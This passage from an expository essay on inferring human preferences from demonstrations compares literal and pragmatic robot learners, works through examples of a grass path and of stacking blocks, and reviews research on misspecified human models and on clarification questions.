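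Model A matches these frequencies exactly. Model B matches them for the people who dislike grass but reverses them for the others, predicting two thirds on the verge and one third on the lawn. The probability of all nine choices is $(2/3)^6(1/3)^3$ under model A and $(2/3)^4(1/3)^5$ under model B, so the choices are four times as probable under A.

Now suppose a robot uses each model to infer whether a person dislikes grass, starting from even odds. Both models are certain about anyone on the road or the lawn, so only the three people on the verge matter. Model A gives each of them an even chance of disliking grass. Model B gives them a one-in-three chance. Since one of the three dislikes grass and two don't mind it, the probability that each model assigns to the truth about all three is

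$$\text{A: }\left(\tfrac12\right)^3=0.125\qquad\qquad \text{B: }\tfrac13\times\left(\tfrac23\right)^2=0.148$$

Model B is worse at predicting what people do but better at inferring what they want.

This result depends on the even starting odds, which are wrong for these nine people. If the robot knew that twice as many people don't mind grass as do, model A would score 0.148 and model B only 0.128. Model B did better before because its mistake about behavior happened to cancel a mistake about how common each kind of person is. The example still applies to an observer on the grass path, who may also know little about how common teachers and grass lovers are. If she chooses a model of people only because it predicts their routes well, she may guess worse about what they like.

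### A robot that nobody can correct

Milli and Dragan's results suggest that robots should interpret people literally. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, reply that a literal robot can leave a person with no way to correct it. In their example, a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure. One block already stands on top of another, and two remain. The human may want both at the side, or one at the side and one on top, and she doesn't care about the order. Each correct block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

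Let $b$ be the robot's initial belief that she wants both blocks at the side. If she does, and she acts perfectly for the reward, she certainly places her block there. If she wants one in each position, she places it at the side half the time. When a literal robot sees her place it at the side, its belief becomes

$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If $b$ is below 1/3, this is below one half. For example, a robot that starts at 0.25 reaches only 0.40, so it puts its own block on top and completes the wrong structure. She can't prevent this by putting her block on top instead, because the robot would then be certain that she wanted one in each position. Being more careful wouldn't help her either, because the formula already assumes she makes no mistakes.

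A pragmatic robot avoids this limit by modeling what a teacher would do. A teacher who wants one block in each position starts with the one on top, because that leaves no doubt about her goal. If she starts at the side instead, she must want both blocks there. As her choices become perfectly rational, the robot's belief that she does rises to 1, however low it was at first.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this kind of reasoning leads to the best possible outcome when the set of goals is finite, the human and the robot start with the same beliefs, and both act almost perfectly rationally. Each goal must also have signals that no other goal shares, and sending them must take no extra effort. The blocks meet this last condition because the human has to place one anyway and can choose either order. The detour on our grass path doesn't, because it takes an extra step.

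Milli and Dragan's original version of the grass example is closer to the blocks case, since the person gives up nothing by teaching. The cap appears there too. If a literal robot thinks there is a 25 percent chance that grass is off limits, seeing someone keep to the pavement can raise its estimate to at most 40 percent.

The pragmatic robot's advantage also depends on the teacher being almost perfectly rational. Suppose the robot starts with a belief of 0.25 and the teacher imagines a literal robot with noise λ = 1. If her own choices are equally noisy, seeing her place a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief to only 0.40, which is no higher than the literal robot can reach. Her noise would have to fall to about 0.2 for the belief to reach 0.86.

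The two papers are consistent. With nearly perfect players and a starting belief of 0.25, the literal robot in the block game earns 1.5 points on average, whether or not the human is teaching. The pragmatic robot earns 2 points with a teacher and 1.25 with a literal human. Milli and Dragan's proof predicts this order. But the pragmatic robot does better here if more than a third of people are teaching, whereas in the grass example it needed 87 percent. The safer assumption on average therefore depends on the task and on how many people teach.

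Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's main argument is about control rather than average payoff. They argue that a pragmatic robot responds more to what a person does than a literal one, even if its model of her is inaccurate. If the pragmatic robot misunderstands someone who wants one block in each position, she can start with the top block next time. Someone who wants both blocks at the side has no such option with the literal robot. This helps only if people can work out how the robot interprets them.

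### If the person might like the deviation

Neither paper's robot can infer that the human likes the deviation itself. In the tile task, every color was worth either 0 or −2, and in the block game nobody enjoyed placing a block at the side first. Allowing for such preferences could change both results.

Milli and Dragan's proof works for any set of rewards, but teaching can more easily do harm when the set is wider. Suppose a literal robot is going to carry the walker along the original path and gives equal chances to grass being worth −2, 0 or +2. After seeing one detour, it takes her over the grass. A neutral teacher who thinks the robot is considering only −2 and 0 takes the detour with probability 0.731, so the robot makes this mistake 73 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent if she weren't teaching. If walkers who dislike grass also teach and grass lovers walk as before, teaching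 lowers the average payoff from the robot's trip across all three kinds of walker from 0.11 points to −0.01. The second inequality in the proof no longer holds, so the proof doesn't guarantee the ranking.

The literal robot's slight lead in the tile data could also disappear if the robots could infer that a color was worth points. The literal robot might then mistake the Show group's loops for a sign that they liked the color, while the pragmatic robot could explain the loops as teaching. Milli and Dragan did not test this.

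In the block game, some people might want one block in each position but enjoy starting at the side enough to risk a misunderstanding. Suppose 25 percent of people want both blocks at the side and 15 percent have this preference. When a pragmatic robot sees someone start at the side, its belief that she wants both blocks there rises to 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625 instead of 1. If more than 25 percent have the preference, its belief stays below one half. The pragmatic robot's belief is then capped too, and someone who wants both blocks at the side again has no way to correct the robot.

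### How wrong can a model of the demonstrator be?

Every learner in these examples relies on a model of how people turn rewards into actions, and no such model is exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors are harmless. They first required the learner to recover a reward that ranks all ways of acting in the same order as the true one. A learner who assumes the noisy-choice rule can be wrong about the amount of noise, because that error changes the size of the inferred reward but not the ranking. Any other departure from the rule produces a wrong ranking for at least some rewards. A learner who assumes that people act perfectly has no guarantee of recovering the right ranking.

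The teacher takes the longer route more than half the time. Noise alone would never make a literal walker who is neutral about grass do that, so a learner who assumes that the teacher is literal cannot dismiss her choices as noise and has to change his estimate of what she values.

Skalse and Abate then showed that a small error in predicted behavior doesn't guarantee a small error in the reward. This holds for any model in which behavior changes continuously with the reward, including the noisy-choice rule. Suppose a detour is worth 0.02 points more than the short route to one walker and 0.02 points less to another. The first takes it with probability 0.505 and the second with probability 0.495. A learner who is off by one percentage point could confuse them and recommend the wrong route. As Skalse and Abate acknowledge, their proof relies on people who care very little either way, and such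 cases may be unlikely. The companion also loses little by choosing the wrong route for someone who hardly cares. But they also found that even a tiny error about how heavily people discount the future, or about what their actions lead to, can produce a large error in the inferred reward.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic. They also construct cases where a small error in the model of the human leads to a large error in the reward, but those cases need a person whose biases fall on exactly the actions in the data. Under a condition called strong log-concavity, which means roughly that the fit worsens steadily as the learner moves away from the best reward, they prove that

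$$\text{expected squared error in the reward}\;\le\;\frac{2}{c}\times\text{error in the model of the human}$$

Here $c$ measures how quickly the fit worsens, and the error in the model is a standard measure of how much the person's choice probabilities differ from the assumed ones. In experiments with simulated biases and with real people landing a simulated spacecraft, small errors in the model did not cause large errors in the reward.

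On the grass path, a learner who assumes that the teacher is literal overestimates the value of grass by 0.416 × κ, where κ is the strength of the teacher's wish to teach. If that wish is slight (κ = 0.48), the error is only 0.2 and the learner still takes the right route, but if it is strong (κ = 4.81), the error is 2 and he takes the wrong one.

Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues leave the log-concavity condition mostly unexamined and assume that a single reward fits the data best. The second assumption excludes the grass path case, where liking and teaching fit equally well when the learner is also unsure about κ.

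Knowing what kind of demonstrator it is watching may matter more to a learner than whether she acts efficiently. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew how simulated people were irrational with robots that always assumed the noisy-choice rule. Using the wrong model did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one case, a short-sighted person went for a nearby reward because she couldn't see a better one further away, and the robot concluded that she didn't think the distant reward was much better. A robot that mistakes teaching for liking makes a similar error, because it attributes to the demonstrator's tastes what comes from how she chooses.

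### Asking and stating an interpretation

The companion could also just ask. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) penalizes an AI assistant for each part of such an exchange, including the user's effort to read and answer a question and the harm of receiving the wrong help. Suppose the walker loses 0.1 points by listening to the companion and another 0.3 by answering. At $p=0.5$, a reliable answer is worth 0.5 points on the first trip, which already exceeds the 0.4 points lost by asking. At $p=0.8$, the answer is worth only 0.2 points per trip, so he should ask only if he expects to take her at least three times.

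If he is fairly confident, it may be better to tell her what he thinks and let her object. At $p=0.8$ he could say, "You like the grass, so I'll go that way." She has to reply only if he is wrong, which happens one time in five. She loses 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.16 points on average, less than the 0.2 points the exchange is worth even on a single trip. This works only if her silence means she agrees, and some people would rather put up with a bumpy ride than correct a friend.

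These figures are for an answer that is always right. If it is right only 80 percent of the time, its value at $p=0.5$ falls from 0.5 to 0.3 points per trip.

A robot can also ask for another demonstration. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) proposes this for a related problem. When someone carries a cup past a laptop at varying distances, a robot can't tell whether she doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it. The paper's robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names one it is unsure about, and asks for new demonstrations with that feature in mind.

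Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Their new demonstrations slightly improved the learned reward when the robot named the feature (+0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1). They made it slightly worse when the robot gave no guidance (−0.018) or first showed what it had learned so far (−0.016). Much of the benefit came from knowing which demonstrations to trust for which feature. When the researchers weighted all the demonstrations this way, the differences between the conditions were no longer statistically significant. Naming the feature didn't measurably reduce people's workload, and they didn't clearly prefer it.

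On the grass path, asking for another demonstration could make matters worse. If the companion says that he isn't sure about grass, even a walker who wasn't teaching before may start. She might then take the original detour either because she likes grass or only to show that it is allowed. Merker and colleagues suggest asking people first whether a feature matters to them, which would suit this problem better.

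A learner can also tell the teacher what it has understood so far. In *What Do You Think I Think* (Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni, 2026), people taught a virtual learner a rule for sorting cards. The learner kept track of its own beliefs and of what the teacher probably thought it believed. When these seemed to differ, it told the teacher what she seemed to be trying to teach and named another possibility she hadn't yet ruled out. Among 30 participants, the informativeness of the next cards people chose differed significantly between the kinds of learner, and it was higher with this one. The other learners sometimes made two statements as well, so a second statement alone doesn't explain the benefit.

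*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) studies teachers who take turns without seeing one another's lessons, and so may repeat something the learner already knows. The learner either summarizes its own belief or picks the true statement that best corrects the teacher's idea of what the learner knows. In simulations, uninformed teachers needed about 1.1 rounds per task feature to bring the learner close to the true reward. Corrective statements reduced this to about 0.95, and teachers who always knew what the learner believed needed about 0.8.

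In the human study, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate, taking turns with a simulated teacher whose lessons they couldn't see. Corrective statements brought the robot's final beliefs closer to the truth than either no statements (by 0.30 standard deviations, p = 0.006) or summaries (by 0.24, p = 0.018). When the researchers counted only the improvement from participants' own lessons, corrective statements still did better than no statements, but their advantage over summaries was small and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.476).

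In both studies, the learners knew that people were teaching them and were unsure only what the lesson was. The companion on the grass path doesn't know whether there was a lesson, so he should mention both possibilities. He could say, "I think you like walking on the grass, but maybe you were only showing me that it's allowed." If he said only, "I see that the grass is fine," a teacher and a grass lover could both agree, and he still wouldn't know which way to push the wheelchair.
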